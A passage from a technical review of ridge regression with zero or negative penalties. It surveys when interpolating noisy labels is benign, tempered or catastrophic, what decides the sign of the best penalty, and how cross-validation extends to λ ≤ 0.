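The number of tail features matters as much as their total variance. Suppose that variance stays at 10 but fewer features share it. For m features of equal variance, the exact cost of the fitted noise is close to σ²n/(m − n):

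| Tail features | Variance of each | n/R* | Cost of fitted noise in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1% | 1% of σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10% | 11% of σ² |
| 200 | 0.05 | 50% | 100% of σ² |

With 200 tail features the model still fits every label, but the noise adds about a hundred times as much prediction error. The ratio n/R* gives only the order of magnitude of this error, because the tail part of K is no longer close to a multiple of the identity.

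Even in the favourable case with 10,000 features, the best penalty λ need not be zero. At σ² = 1 the best λ is about 1, and it lowers the excess risk only from 0.0265 to 0.0262. At σ² = 0.1 the best λ is about −4, and it lowers the excess risk from 0.010 to 0.007. When overfitting is benign, the excess risk at λ = 0 is already small, so tuning λ can gain little, but the best λ can still be positive or negative.

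### Benign, tempered and catastrophic spectra

Interpolation is benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R* all tend to zero. Wang, Sonthalia and Hu (2024), in *Near-Interpolators*, credit Neil Mallinar and colleagues with distinguishing two kinds of non-benign overfitting in 2022. In tempered overfitting the excess risk tends to a positive constant, and in catastrophic overfitting it tends to infinity.

For a fixed covariance with infinitely many features, few rates of eigenvalue decay allow benign overfitting. Bartlett and colleagues prove that eigenvalues of the form 1/(iᵅ lnᵝ(i + 1)) are benign only if α = 1 and β > 1 (β here is just an exponent). The eigenvalues must fall slowly enough to leave a long tail, yet fast enough to have a finite sum. In this case rₖ is about k ln k/(β − 1), so k* is of order n/ln n and the excess risk from noise is of order σ²/ln n. Going from 100 observations to 10,000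 only halves this risk.

The class of benign spectra is much wider when the number of features p grows with n. Bartlett and colleagues take eigenvalues that fall exponentially, like e^(−i/τ), and add a small constant ε to each of the first p. Interpolation is benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the added variance εp is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. The lower limit on εp is needed because the head of the spectrum extends until e^(−i/τ) has dropped to about εp/n, and so contains about τ ln(n/(εp)) directions. If εp were exponentially small, the head would use up a fixed share of the observations. Independent measurement noise in the features adds such a constant to the eigenvalues, so benign overfitting is more plausible for wide tables of noisy measurements than the infinite-dimensional result suggests.

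Power-law eigenvalues, μᵢ = i^(−α) with α > 1, are the standard tempered example. Their rank rₖ is about k/(α − 1), so k* is proportional to n and the head never becomes a small part of the data. Wang and colleagues give formulas for the errors of ridge regression in this case, for Gaussian features and a β of bounded length. When p/n is very large, the formulas use two integrals over x from 0 to infinity,

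A = ∫ dx/(1 + txᵅ) and B = ∫ dx/(1 + txᵅ)²,

where t rises with the penalty. The training error is σ²(1 − A)²/(1 − B) and the test error is σ²/(1 − B). An exact fit has A = 1. Integration by parts gives B = (1 − 1/α)A, so the interpolator's test error is ασ². With α = 2, fitting the noise exactly doubles the test error, however much data there is.

If the eigenvalues μᵢ fall faster than any power of i, the same kind of calculation gives the interpolator a test error that grows without limit as the sample size n increases. For μᵢ = e^(−i/τ), the error is about σ²n/τ.

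| Eigenvalues of Σ | Test error of the interpolator for large n | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A few large, plus m equal small ones with m/n → ∞ and total tail variance small against n | σ² | Benign |
| 1/(i ln²(i + 1)) | σ² plus a term of order σ²/ln n | Benign |
| i^(−α), α > 1 | ασ² | Tempered |
| e^(−i/τ) | about σ²n/τ | Catastrophic |

When the covariates have equal variance in every direction, the type of overfitting depends on γ = p/n. *Optimistic Rates* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) recovers the known limit for γ > 1, in which fitting the noise adds σ²/(γ − 1) to the test error. This term is constant for fixed γ, so overfitting is tempered, but it grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

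### Fits that are almost exact

Most people use a tiny ridge penalty or stop gradient descent late, rather than setting the penalty to exactly zero. Whether the precise value of the penalty matters depends on the type of spectrum.

Under benign conditions it hardly matters. For Gaussian features, Zhou and colleagues bounded the test error of every linear predictor at once. Apart from lower-order terms,

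test error ≤ (√(training error) + ‖β̂‖√(c/n))²,

where c is again the total tail variance. Earlier bounds of this type contained a factor of 200,000 log³n, and Zhou and colleagues reduced it to 1. Any larger factor would be useless here, because fitting the noise already makes the second term as large as σ.

The bound also shows why the risk curve is flat. A ridge penalty λ leaves a share f = λ/(λ + c) of the noise unfitted, so the square root of the training error is fσ. The tail coefficients that fit the rest have length (1 − f)σ√(n/c), which becomes (1 − f)σ when multiplied by √(c/n). The two terms add up to σ at every λ, because a larger penalty only moves noise from the coefficients to the residuals.

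Zhou and colleagues proved that the excess risk tends to zero uniformly over the part of the ridge path where the estimate is allowed a norm of at least ‖β‖, up to and including the interpolator. Their simulation had 600 observations, one signal feature with coefficient 1 and variance 1, 12,000 tail features with variance 0.0025, and σ² = 0.5. Averaged over ten trials, the test error stayed roughly flat as the norm of the estimate grew beyond ‖β‖, while the training error kept changing. Applied to this simulation, the approximations used for the 10,000-feature example give the interpolator a test error of about 0.53, compared with a minimum of 0.5.

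A well-tuned ridge penalty can make the excess risk tend to zero without the condition n/R* → 0, which is needed when the penalty is not tuned. The theorem does not cover negative penalties, but under its conditions the excess risk at λ = 0 already tends to zero, so a negative penalty cannot improve on it in the limit.

With power-law eigenvalues the curve is not flat. Wang and colleagues fixed the training error at some fraction of σ² and let n grow. In the scaling used here, the penalty that achieves this shrinks like n^(1−α). Their formulas give the following test errors, in multiples of σ², when p/n is very large:

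| Training error | Test error, α = 1.25 | Test error, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of σ² | 1.07 | 1.22 |
| 5% of σ² | 1.19 | 1.71 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 2.00 |

The signal has no effect on these numbers, because penalties this small leave it almost unshrunk when n is large. Raising the penalty on this scale always lowers the test error towards σ². With no penalty, the test error therefore exceeds σ² by (α − 1)σ². Stopping at 5 per cent of the noise level removes only about a quarter of that excess, and the same formulas show that a negative penalty increases it.

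The coefficients of these near-interpolators also grow quickly. Wang and colleagues proved that their squared norm is at least of order n^α, because the noise vector has squared length nσ² and much of it must be fitted along directions where s² is only about n^(1−α). Bounds that multiply the squared norm by the total variance and divide by n therefore grow like n^(α−1), while the test error stays finite, so a large norm is not evidence of a bad predictor on such data.

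In experiments, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks with one or five hidden layers trained on the same synthetic data. Faster eigenvalue decay was associated with a worse trade-off between training and test error. They saw the same pattern in kernel regression on a public data set about forests. No theorem covers the neural network results.

### Test inputs that an adversary can move

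Low-variance directions are harmless only if new inputs also vary little along them. In the 10,000-feature example with σ = 1, the fitted noise gives the tail coefficients a combined length of about 3.2, three times the signal coefficient. Moving a new input by 0.1 in the worst direction would change its prediction by about 0.32.

In 2021 Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues, in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, analysed such attacks for equal-variance Gaussian features and a β of length 1. The attacker may move each test input by a distance of up to ε, but only perpendicular to β, so the correct answer does not change. Let P be the squared length of the part of β̂ perpendicular to β, and R the ordinary excess risk. The attack always adds ε√P to the size of the error. Since the ordinary error is Gaussian with variance R, the average squared error under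 attack is

R + ε²P + √(8ε²PR/π).

Donhauser and colleagues derived the limits of R and P for every positive penalty in the proportional regime. Without label noise, ordinary risk gives no reason to use a penalty here, since the best λ is pσ²/‖β‖² = 0. The risk under attack does. With two features per observation and ε = 0.4, their formulas give:

| Penalty | R | P | Risk under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
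| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.766 |
| 0.2n | 0.517 | 0.188 | 0.746 |

The penalty reduces the perpendicular part by a quarter and raises the ordinary risk by only 3 per cent. The net gain is small at this ε but grows as ε increases. At ε = 1 the interpolator has a risk of 1.31 under attack, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

Simulations with n = 1,000 matched the formulas. Donhauser and colleagues also trained small neural networks to distinguish two digits, using images from which they had removed doubtful examples. Stopping early raised accuracy under attack by up to a few percentage points. The linear result assumes equal variances, the setting least favourable to interpolation. It still shows that the best penalty depends on the error measure as well as the data, because the same estimates are best at λ = 0 under one measure and at λ > 0 under the other. The result also applies to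 shifts in the average test input, since the risk under attack is an upper bound on the risk after any shift of size ε perpendicular to β.

### A fixed number of inputs

In all the strongly benign examples, the number of features grows faster than the sample size. Many problems instead have only a few inputs, and the goal is to fit a smooth function of them. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) studied exact fits in this setting. A Sobolev norm measures roughness by adding up the average size of a function's derivatives up to order m, with an exponent q that sets the type of average. For q = 2, the minimum-norm interpolator in such a space is again a ridgeless regression, with infinitely many features whose i-th eigenvalue falls roughly like i^(−2m/d) for d inputs.

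Karhadkar and colleagues proved that when m is between d/q and 1.5d/q, the excess risk of an interpolator stays above a positive constant with high probability, no matter how large n is. For example, with three inputs and q = 2, this covers functions with two derivatives. The result applies to every interpolator whose norm is within a fixed factor of the smallest possible, so choosing a slightly different exact fit doesn't help.

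The proof uses the spacing between points, which is about n^(−1/d) for n points in a fixed d-dimensional region. Placing a separate smooth bump at each point gives an interpolator, and its norm is an upper bound on the minimum norm. A function with a norm of that order cannot change too abruptly, so if it fits a badly wrong label, it must also be wrong throughout a ball around that point whose radius is a fixed fraction of the spacing. A constant fraction of the points have bad labels and enough room around them, so the total volume of their balls does not shrink as n grows.

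This is only a lower bound, so it does not distinguish tempered from catastrophic overfitting. For q = 2, the range of m corresponds to power-law exponents between 1 and 1.5, where the formula for Gaussian features would give an excess risk between zero and half of σ². An analyst with few inputs and noisy labels therefore has good reason to keep the penalty positive, since collecting more data will not remove the excess error from an exact fit.

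### Interpolators that minimise other norms

Ridge regression and plain gradient descent lead to the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm, but other training methods can minimise other norms. Adamczak and colleagues recall that mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent that measures distance differently, can reach the interpolator with the smallest ℓₐ norm, (Σ|βⱼ|ᵃ)^(1/a), for any a between 1 and infinity. Barzilai and Shamir note that Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, tends towards the smallest ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute coefficient, in various regimes. Proofs for norms other than the Euclidean had mostly relied on Gaussian features.

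Barzilai and Shamir removed that restriction for every a > 1. They assume independent features with light tails and m tail features of equal variance v. With a single signal feature, interpolation is benign if

v·m^(2/a′) ≪ n ≪ m^min(2/a′, 1), where a′ = a/(a − 1).

For the Euclidean norm a′ = 2, and the condition becomes vm ≪ n ≪ m. The 10,000-feature example meets it, since 10 ≪ 100 ≪ 10,000. The required number of tail features, m, rises steeply as a approaches 1. With n = 100, m must be well above 1,000 for a = 1.5 and well above 10¹¹ for a = 1.1. Adamczak and colleagues independently obtained sufficient conditions for the same range of norms under three alternative assumptions about the features, one of which requires only moderate moments.

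Minimising the ℓ₁ norm favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients. With Gaussian features, the interpolator with the smallest ℓ₁ norm can be benign, but its excess risk is about σ²/log(p/n), which shrinks slowly as p/n grows. Barzilai and Shamir constructed a case in which this interpolator is not benign. Every feature takes only two values, plus or minus a constant, and the true coefficients are all zero. For a suitable noise distribution, the excess risk is at least σ²(log n)/9 with probability at least one fifth, and this bound grows with the sample size.

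The failure comes from how the tail features absorb a residual vector z. With Gaussian features, the ℓ₁ norm needed to absorb z is proportional to the Euclidean length of z, so the fit sets the signal coefficient almost by least squares. If the features are ±v^(1/2) and there are enough of them to contain every possible pattern of signs, the ℓ₁ norm is instead proportional to the largest absolute entry of z. The signal coefficient then minimises the largest absolute residual, and one extreme label can determine it.

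The construction needs more than 2n·2ⁿ features, about 10³² for n = 100, and its lower bound is still below σ² at n = 1,000. This exact case won't arise in practice, but it shows that the Gaussian guarantee for ℓ₁ does not carry over to other well-behaved features. Barzilai and Shamir also give a small example, with 75 observations and 2,000 cosine features, where the ℓ₁ interpolator is visibly worse than the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ ones.

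Sparsity alone is also a poor reason to interpolate with the ℓ₁ norm, because the norm that best matches the signal can be bad at absorbing the noise. Adamczak and colleagues describe an earlier result for Gaussian features with equal variances and a single non-zero coefficient. With n² features, interpolating with an ℓₐ norm, where a is slightly above 1, gives an excess risk near σ²/n, up to logarithmic factors. The ℓ₁ interpolator has a much larger excess risk of σ²/log n.

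### Rare training sets with very large errors

The results so far describe typical or average risk. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) examines how often an interpolator does much worse than usual. It studies independent features with equal variance, where the fitted noise adds σ² Σⱼ 1/sⱼ² to the risk, so a single very small sⱼ² is enough to ruin the predictions.

A small sⱼ² arises when one training input lies almost in the span of the others. There are p − n + 1 dimensions perpendicular to that span, so the chance that the input lies within a small distance a of the span is proportional to a^(p−n+1). The risk this adds exceeds x when the distance is below about σ/√x. This is why, for fixed n and p > n, the chance that the excess risk is more than x above the bias falls like x^(−(p−n+1)/2), as Zhu and Lu proved. The average risk is infinite when p = n + 1,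 and the variance of the risk is infinite for p up to n + 3.

In the proportional regime, the probability that the minimum-norm interpolator's risk exceeds its typical value by any fixed amount is about exp(−½|γ − 1| n log n). For ridge regression with a penalty that grows in proportion to n, this probability is at most exp(−Cn²) for some constant C > 0. Ridge regression replaces 1/sⱼ² with sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ)², which never exceeds 1/(4λ), and this limits how much any single direction can add to the risk. Zhu and Lu also showed that every exact linear interpolator has a tail at least as heavy as the minimum-norm interpolator's, because all of them must fit the noise along the same directions with small sⱼ².

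How much this matters in practice depends on p − n. At n = 100 and p = 200, the leading term of the formula gives a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is negligible. When p is only slightly above n, large errors are common, and a positive penalty is a simple protection against them.

A negative penalty moves the pole above zero, so the fit breaks when the smallest sⱼ² falls to the pole rather than to zero. This is far more likely, and it was already common in the digit experiment.

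## What decides the sign of the best ridge penalty, 2020 to 2023

Kobak and colleagues calculated the slope of the error at λ = 0 for one family of covariances and one coefficient vector. Wu and Xu derived the risk in the proportional regime for both positive and negative λ, covering a wide class of covariances and coefficient patterns. Their result shows that the sign of the best penalty depends on the noise level and on how the signal is spread across high- and low-variance directions.

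### The risk at every penalty

Wu and Xu divide every feature by √n, so their λ is 1/n times the λ in the ridge formula used so far. Numbers from their theory use their scaling here. For each principal direction of the features, h is the variance of the features along it (before the division by √n), and g is the mean squared true coefficient along it. If β is fixed rather than random, g is the squared coefficient. E denotes the average over all p directions.

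The formula depends on λ through an effective penalty κ, which solves

κ = λ + γ E[hκ/(h + κ)].

The second term is the implicit ridge. A direction with h far below κ contributes its whole variance to the average, as the tail directions did in the earlier approximations, while a direction with h far above κ contributes only about κ. The fit then keeps, on average over training sets, a share

q = h/(h + κ)

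of the true coefficient along a direction with variance h. In the limit, the test error, including the unavoidable σ², is

R(λ) = (σ² + γ E[gh(1 − q)²]) / (1 − γ E[q²]).

The total signal variance in the labels is γE[gh], so the second term of the numerator is the part of that variance that the fit misses. The denominator, called M below, lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by M increases both terms, because the missed signal acts like noise in the training labels and the fitted coefficients absorb some of each.

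Wu and Xu write the formula with m = 1/κ, the limit of the average of 1/(s² + λ) over the n eigenvalues s² of K. Their theorem requires the values of h to lie between two positive bounds, and the standardised features to be independent with enough finite moments. The theorem holds for every λ above −(√γ − 1)² times the smallest h, and this range does not reach the pole. In simulations with 300 observations and 600 features, the measured risk matched the formula, including for negative λ.

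### Two slopes that can oppose each other

Differentiating the formula gives

R′(λ) = (2γ/κM²) · (bias part − variance part),

where

variance part = (σ²/M) E[q²(1 − q)],

bias part = κ ( E[g q²(1 − q)] − (γ/M) E[q²(1 − q)] E[g q(1 − q)] ).

The variance part is positive whenever there is noise, and it enters with a minus sign, so a larger penalty always reduces the error due to noise at any λ where the formula holds. The bias part can have either sign.

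Its meaning is clearest at λ = 0. There the equation for κ reduces to γE[q] = 1, which means that the shares kept along all p directions add up to exactly n. It follows that M = γE[q(1 − q)], and the bias part becomes

κ E[q(1 − q)] · Cov(g, q).

The covariance is taken across directions, each weighted by q(1 − q). Raising the penalty from zero therefore increases the bias exactly when the directions that the fit already learns well also have large true coefficients. The weights are largest where the fit keeps about half the coefficient, so directions that it learns almost completely, or hardly at all, have little influence on the sign.

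Since q increases with h, the covariance is positive if g tends to increase with h, and negative if g tends to decrease. Wu and Xu proved the corresponding theorem:

- If the average g at a given variance h strictly increases with h, the bias part is positive for every λ ≥ 0. Without noise, or with little of it, the best λ is negative.
- If the average g strictly decreases with h, the bias part is negative at zero and at every negative λ that the theorem covers. The best λ is positive even when the labels contain no noise at all.
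- If the average g does not depend on h, the best λ is σ²/E[g], which is Dobriban and Wager's formula under a weaker assumption.

The argument for λ = 0 extends easily to other penalties. For λ > 0, M exceeds γE[q(1 − q)] by λ/κ, which makes the subtracted term in the bias part smaller, so a bias part that was already positive stays positive. For λ < 0, M is less than γE[q(1 − q)], which makes the subtracted term larger, so a bias part that was already negative stays negative.

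A strict ordering is more than the sign at zero needs. Setting the two parts equal at λ = 0 gives a threshold for the noise: a slightly negative penalty beats the interpolator if

σ² < κM · Cov(g, q) / (average of q),

with the same weights q(1 − q) in the average. Coefficients that are large in most of the strong directions and small in a few of them can still satisfy this.

With fewer features than observations, Wu and Xu proved that the best λ is never negative, whatever the alignment.

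### An example with two variances

One of Wu and Xu's designs, with two features per observation, illustrates the trade-off. Three quarters of the directions have variance 1 and one quarter have variance 5. The signal strength g equals the variance h, so the coefficients are aligned. The total signal variance is 2 × (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 25) = 14.

At λ = 0 the equation for κ reduces to a quadratic in m, 5m² − 2m − 1 = 0, whose positive root, 0.690, gives κ = 1.449. The table shows the formula's results at this penalty and three others. The 1/M column is the factor by which the fit multiplies the noise variance.

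| λ | Share kept, variance 5 | Share kept, variance 1 | Risk without noise | 1/M | Risk with σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 2.51 | 2.72 | 5.23 |
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 2.57 | 2.22 | 4.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 2.81 | 1.82 | 4.63 |
| 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 2.92 | 1.73 | 4.65 |

The best penalty is about −0.10 without noise and about +0.20 with σ² = 1. In the usual scaling, which multiplies these values by the 300 observations, they are about −30 and +60. The smallest s² is about 0.23 in the table's scaling, so the pole is at a penalty of about −0.23, well below the best negative penalty.

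The noise threshold is σ² = 0.31, or about 2 per cent of the signal variance. Few real prediction problems have so little label noise. Even with no noise, the negative penalty lowers the risk by less than 3 per cent.

The condition is much easier to meet when there are more features per observation. With ten features per observation and the same two variances, the threshold rises to σ² = 16.5 against a signal variance of 70, or about 24 per cent. The implicit ridge is then much stronger (κ is 16.7 instead of 1.4), so the interpolator shrinks the coefficients in the strong directions to 23 per cent of their true size, while multiplying the noise by only 1.19. A negative penalty therefore has more shrinkage to undo and adds less noise in doing so. This agrees with the simulation of Kobak and colleagues, in which the best penalty turned negative only once p was large enough.

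Reversing the alignment makes the best penalty positive. If g = 1/h, the weak directions have the larger coefficients. With two features per observation and no noise, the best penalty is then about +0.12, but it lowers the risk only from 1.225 to 1.215.

### Strong and weak features

Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2020) independently reached a closely related result in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*. They assume Gaussian features and random coefficients with mean zero, where each coefficient's variance is a function of the feature variance along the same principal direction. Assuming random coefficients is less restrictive than it seems, because they proved that the expected error for any fixed β equals the average error over random coefficients with the same mean square within each group of equal-variance directions. Given those mean squares, the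 expected error doesn't depend on the signs of the coefficients or their distribution within a group.

Their main example has strong features with variance ρ₁ and weak features with variance ρ₂. Let r² be the expected squared length of β. The mean squared coefficient is φ₁r²/p in the strong directions and φ₂r²/p in the weak ones. With two features per observation and half of the features in each group, φ₁ and φ₂ average to 1, and the slope of the risk at λ = 0 is zero or positive exactly when

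(r²/σ²) · ρ₁ρ₂/(√ρ₁ + √ρ₂)² · [ (φ₁√ρ₁ + φ₂√ρ₂)/(√ρ₁ + √ρ₂) − 1 ] ≥ 1.

The term in square brackets measures alignment. It is zero when φ₁ = φ₂ and negative when the weak features have the larger coefficients, in which case no amount of signal satisfies the inequality. Wu and Xu's formula gives the same threshold here, which is a check on both derivations.

Suppose the variances are 4 and 1, and the strong half of the features accounts for 90 per cent of the squared length of β. The bracket is then 0.27 and the factor before it 0.44, so r² must be at least 8.4 times σ². The signal's variance in the labels must therefore be at least about 31 times the noise variance. Even if the weak features had no effect, r² would have to be at least 6.75 times σ².

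Richards and colleagues describe this as a case in which interpolation is optimal despite noise. This is true among penalties of zero or more. If negative penalties are allowed, the interpolator is the best ridge estimate only when the two sides are equal, and a slightly negative penalty does better when the inequality is strict.

### A long tail and the floor under λ

These formulas require every feature variance to stay between two fixed bounds while n and p grow in proportion. The noise multiplier 1/M at λ = 0 then exceeds 1 by at least a fixed amount, so the excess risk of an interpolator of noisy labels cannot tend to zero. Finding out how much a negative penalty can help when overfitting is close to benign requires a theory that allows very many tiny variances.

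Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, supplied one, in a paper whose final version appeared in 2023. They keep the usual scaling of λ and cut the principal directions after position k, as Bartlett and colleagues had done for λ = 0. Let μᵢ be the variances, βᵢ the coefficients along the principal directions, and c the sum of the tail variances. Up to constant factors, the squared bias is at most

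Σᵢ﹥ₖ μᵢβᵢ² + ((λ + c)/n)² Σᵢ≤ₖ βᵢ²/μᵢ,

and the variance is at most

σ² ( k/n + n Σᵢ﹥ₖ μᵢ² / (λ + c)² ).

The first sum is the signal in the tail, which the model does not learn. The second is the bias of ordinary ridge regression on the head alone, with penalty λ + c. The variance is the noise term of Bartlett and colleagues with λ + c in place of c.

The bounds hold with high probability for each n, provided that the tail part of K, after adding λI, has all its eigenvalues within a constant factor of one another. Roughly, this requires a tail with a large effective rank, and training inputs whose tail parts have similar lengths. Unlike the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues, these bounds do not need independent features. Tsigler and Bartlett also proved lower bounds of the same form under stronger assumptions. The variance bound assumes independent features, and the bias bound assumes coefficients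 with random signs and standardised features whose order does not matter.

With κ = (λ + c)/n, their bounds can be rewritten, again up to constants, as

Σᵢ μᵢβᵢ²(1 − qᵢ)² + (σ²/n) Σᵢ qᵢ², where qᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ).

These are the missed signal and the sum of squared shares from Wu and Xu's formula, so the two theories describe the same mechanism. The proportional formula gives exact constants but only for bounded variances, while the bounds apply to spectra for which the excess risk vanishes, without giving constants.

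The sum c also limits how negative λ can be. K has a head part, built from k vectors, and a tail part close to cI. Since n is larger than k, some directions in observation space are perpendicular to all k head vectors, and along them only the tail contributes to K. There K + λI is close to (λ + c)I, which becomes negative once λ falls below about −c, and the estimator has then passed a pole. For independent features, the eigenvalues of the tail part differ from c by at most a constant times nμₖ₊₁ + √(n Σᵢ﹥ₖ μᵢ²), so the usable range ends somewhat before −c. In the simulation of Kobak and colleagues, it ends only a little more than halfway to −c, because 1,000 features are not many compared with 64 observations.

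Bounds that hold only up to a constant factor make it hard to determine the sign of the best penalty. Moving λ from 0 to −c/2 only halves λ + c, which is too small a change to show up in such bounds. To prove an advantage for negative penalties, Tsigler and Bartlett therefore had to take λ very close to −c, so that λ + c is much smaller than c. This is possible only if the tail eigenvalues concentrate tightly around c.

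A spiked covariance, with a few large variances and a long flat tail, has this property. Suppose there are 100 observations, one signal feature with variance 1 and coefficient 1, and a million tail features, each with variance 0.0003 and no effect on the label. Let σ² be 0.1. The tail variances sum to c = 300, while the squared values of the signal feature sum to about 100 over the training set. The interpolator therefore shrinks the signal coefficient to about 100/400, or a quarter of its true value, and its excess risk is about 0.56.

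The eigenvalues of the tail part lie between about 294 and 306, so a penalty of −270 is safe. It leaves a net penalty of about 30 and keeps 100/130, or 77 per cent, of the signal. The squared bias falls to about 0.053 and the noise adds about 0.002, so the excess risk is about a tenth of the interpolator's. Even with a noise variance of 10, ten times the signal variance, the same penalty gives an excess risk of about 0.22, against 0.57 for the interpolator.

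The gain arises because the tail's total variance is large enough to overshrink the signal but is spread over so many features that the fitted noise stays harmless even after a negative λ cancels most of the implicit ridge. The two-variance example lacks this combination. Spreading the same total variance over still more features narrows the band of eigenvalues around c, so λ can move closer to −c. As n grows, if the tail is finely divided, the ratio of the interpolator's excess risk to that of the best ridge estimate can grow without limit.

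The general theorem assumes independent features and coefficients with random signs. It chooses k as the first position at which c/(nμₖ₊₁), the tail's effective rank divided by n, exceeds a certain constant. With S = Σᵢ≤ₖ βᵢ²/μᵢ and a large constant C, the best penalty is negative with high probability if three conditions hold:

- **Low noise.** σ² is at most S/C times the smaller of c²/(nk) and c⁴/(n³ Σᵢ﹥ₖ μᵢ²).
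- **A jump in effective rank.** At position k, the ratio c/(nμₖ₊₁) does not merely pass the constant that defines k but exceeds the larger constant C.
- **Little signal in the tail.** Σᵢ﹥ₖ μᵢβᵢ² is at most (S/C)(c/n)².

In the spiked example, the effective rank divided by n jumps from 3 before the signal feature to 10,000 after it. The condition on the tail signal is there because the model never learns that part of the signal, and because that part acts as extra noise while the model fits the head. A negative penalty amplifies this noise.

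The simulation model of Kobak and colleagues, with its single strong direction, is the simplest instance of this setting. Tsigler and Bartlett leave open whether their conditions are necessary, since they have no matching lower bounds for penalties close to −c. They also leave the constants unspecified, so an analyst cannot use the theorem to determine whether a particular data set is of the type it describes.

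### Weighting the penalty by direction

A single λ treats every direction alike. If the trouble in aligned data is that the penalty falls too heavily on the strong directions, the obvious remedy is to penalise those directions less, rather than to penalise all of them by a negative amount. Wu and Xu examined this with a weighted ridge estimator,

(XᵀX + λW)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where W is a positive definite matrix with the same principal directions as Σ. They proved that, with λ tuned, the best weight in each direction is 1/g, the inverse of the signal strength there. The result does not depend on the noise level or on the feature variances.

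Rescaling each direction by its weight gives all directions the same signal strength, so the formula for unrelated g and h applies and the best λ is σ². This is positive when there is noise and zero when there is none, whereas a single λ without the rescaling should be negative for the same aligned data.

The two-variance example shows how much more the weights achieve. The table includes principal component regression, which here means least squares on only the strong quarter of the directions.

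| Estimator | Risk without noise | Risk with σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 2.57 | 4.80 |
| Ridge with the best single λ | 2.51 | 4.63 |
| Least squares on the strong directions | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Ridge with the best weights and λ = σ² | 1.81 | 3.87 |

Without noise, the best negative penalty improves on the interpolator by 0.07, and the best weights improve on it by 0.76. The weights do better because they raise the share kept in the strong directions from 0.78 to 0.93 and lower it from 0.41 to 0.36 in the weak ones, where there is little signal to recover. The penalty of −0.10 raises both shares, to 0.81 and 0.45. The shares of any interpolator of this kind add up to n, so weighting moves some of that fixed total towards the directions with signal. A negative λ only increases the total, and it also fits more noise.

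Lolas (2020), in *Regularization in High-Dimensional Regression and Classification via Random Matrix Theory*, proved that when the coefficients are independent with mean zero and equal variance, no other way of rescaling the singular directions of X does better in the limit than ridge with the Bayesian penalty pσ²/r². The alternatives include gradient descent stopped at any step and ridge with any negative λ. The ridge penalty assumes equal variance, so it has the wrong shape when the coefficients favour some directions. Richards and colleagues call this prior misspecification, and point out that the best linear estimator for such coefficients does not interpolate noisy labels. If only λ can be adjusted, a negative value can be the best available correction.

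The objection is limited in practice because the ideal weights depend on the unknown coefficients. Analysts can estimate Σ from unlabelled inputs, but they usually have no direct way to estimate the signal strength in each of p directions. Wu and Xu suggest taking W to be a power of Σ and choosing the exponent by cross-validation. In their simulations, some powers did better than ordinary ridge. The two-variance example suits this method unusually well, because its signal strength equals the variance and so the exponent −1 gives exactly the ideal weights. On real data, signal strength and variance are likely to be less closely related, and a poor choice of exponent can do harm.

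Weights also change which interpolator the limit λ → 0 selects, and here the best weighting does depend on the noise. Wu and Xu showed that, among weighted interpolators, W = Σ minimises the variance and weights of 1/g minimise the bias. In the example, weighting by Σ lowers the noise multiplier from 2.22 to 2.00 but raises the risk without noise from 2.57 to 7.00. Weights of 1/g lower the risk without noise to 1.81 but raise the noise multiplier to 2.66.

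Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021), in *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*, found the best interpolator among those that are linear in the labels and may use the feature covariance Σ, the signal-to-noise ratio and the covariance of the coefficients, but not the true coefficients or the noise. This interpolator is the Bayesian estimate plus the coefficient vector that fits that estimate's training residuals exactly while changing predictions on new inputs as little as possible. Gradient descent reaches the same solution if it starts from the Bayesian estimate and multiplies each gradient by Σ⁻¹.

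Oravkin and Rebeschini constructed examples in which the minimum-norm interpolator predicts worse than the interpolator they built from a Bayesian estimate. The gap can be an arbitrarily large factor, because the minimum-norm interpolator's variance diverges as the feature variances become more extreme. In their experiments, when the coefficients had no preferred direction, a version that estimated Σ and the signal-to-noise ratio from the training set alone predicted almost equally well, so the advantage does not come only from knowing more about the data. With noisy labels, the Bayesian estimate still predicts better than the interpolator built from it, so an analyst who can compute the estimate has no predictive reason to make it interpolate.

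## Choosing a negative penalty from data, and how negative it can be, 2021 to 2026

Wu and Xu's sign conditions depend on the noise level and the true coefficients, which an analyst does not know. In practice, people estimate the test error at many candidate penalties and choose the one with the lowest estimate. Patil and colleagues noted in 2024 that most software packages try only positive candidates. Searching for negative penalties requires an error estimate that still works when the model fits the training data exactly, and a rule for how far below zero to search.

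### Cross-validation at and below zero

Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model n times, omitting a different observation each time, and averages the squared errors on the omitted labels. For ridge regression, one fit is enough. The fitted values are Ly, where L = K(K + λI)⁻¹, and the leave-one-out error on observation i is rᵢ/(1 − Lᵢᵢ), where rᵢ is the ordinary residual. Generalised cross-validation (GCV), which dates from the late 1970s, replaces each Lᵢᵢ with the average of the diagonal entries of L.

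Both formulas fail at λ = 0 if the model interpolates. The residuals are then zero and L is the identity, so every error becomes 0/0. The trouble disappears after a little algebra. Write A = (K + λI)⁻¹. The residual vector equals λAy and 1 − Lᵢᵢ equals λAᵢᵢ, so λ cancels:

leave-one-out error on observation i = (Ay)ᵢ / Aᵢᵢ,

GCV(λ) = (1/n)‖Ay‖² / (tr A / n)²,

where tr A is the sum of the diagonal entries of A. These expressions have ordinary values at λ = 0, where A = K⁻¹, and at negative λ. An exact fit leaves no training error to inspect, but K⁻¹y is the rate at which the residuals grow as the penalty moves away from zero, and the test error can be estimated from that rate.

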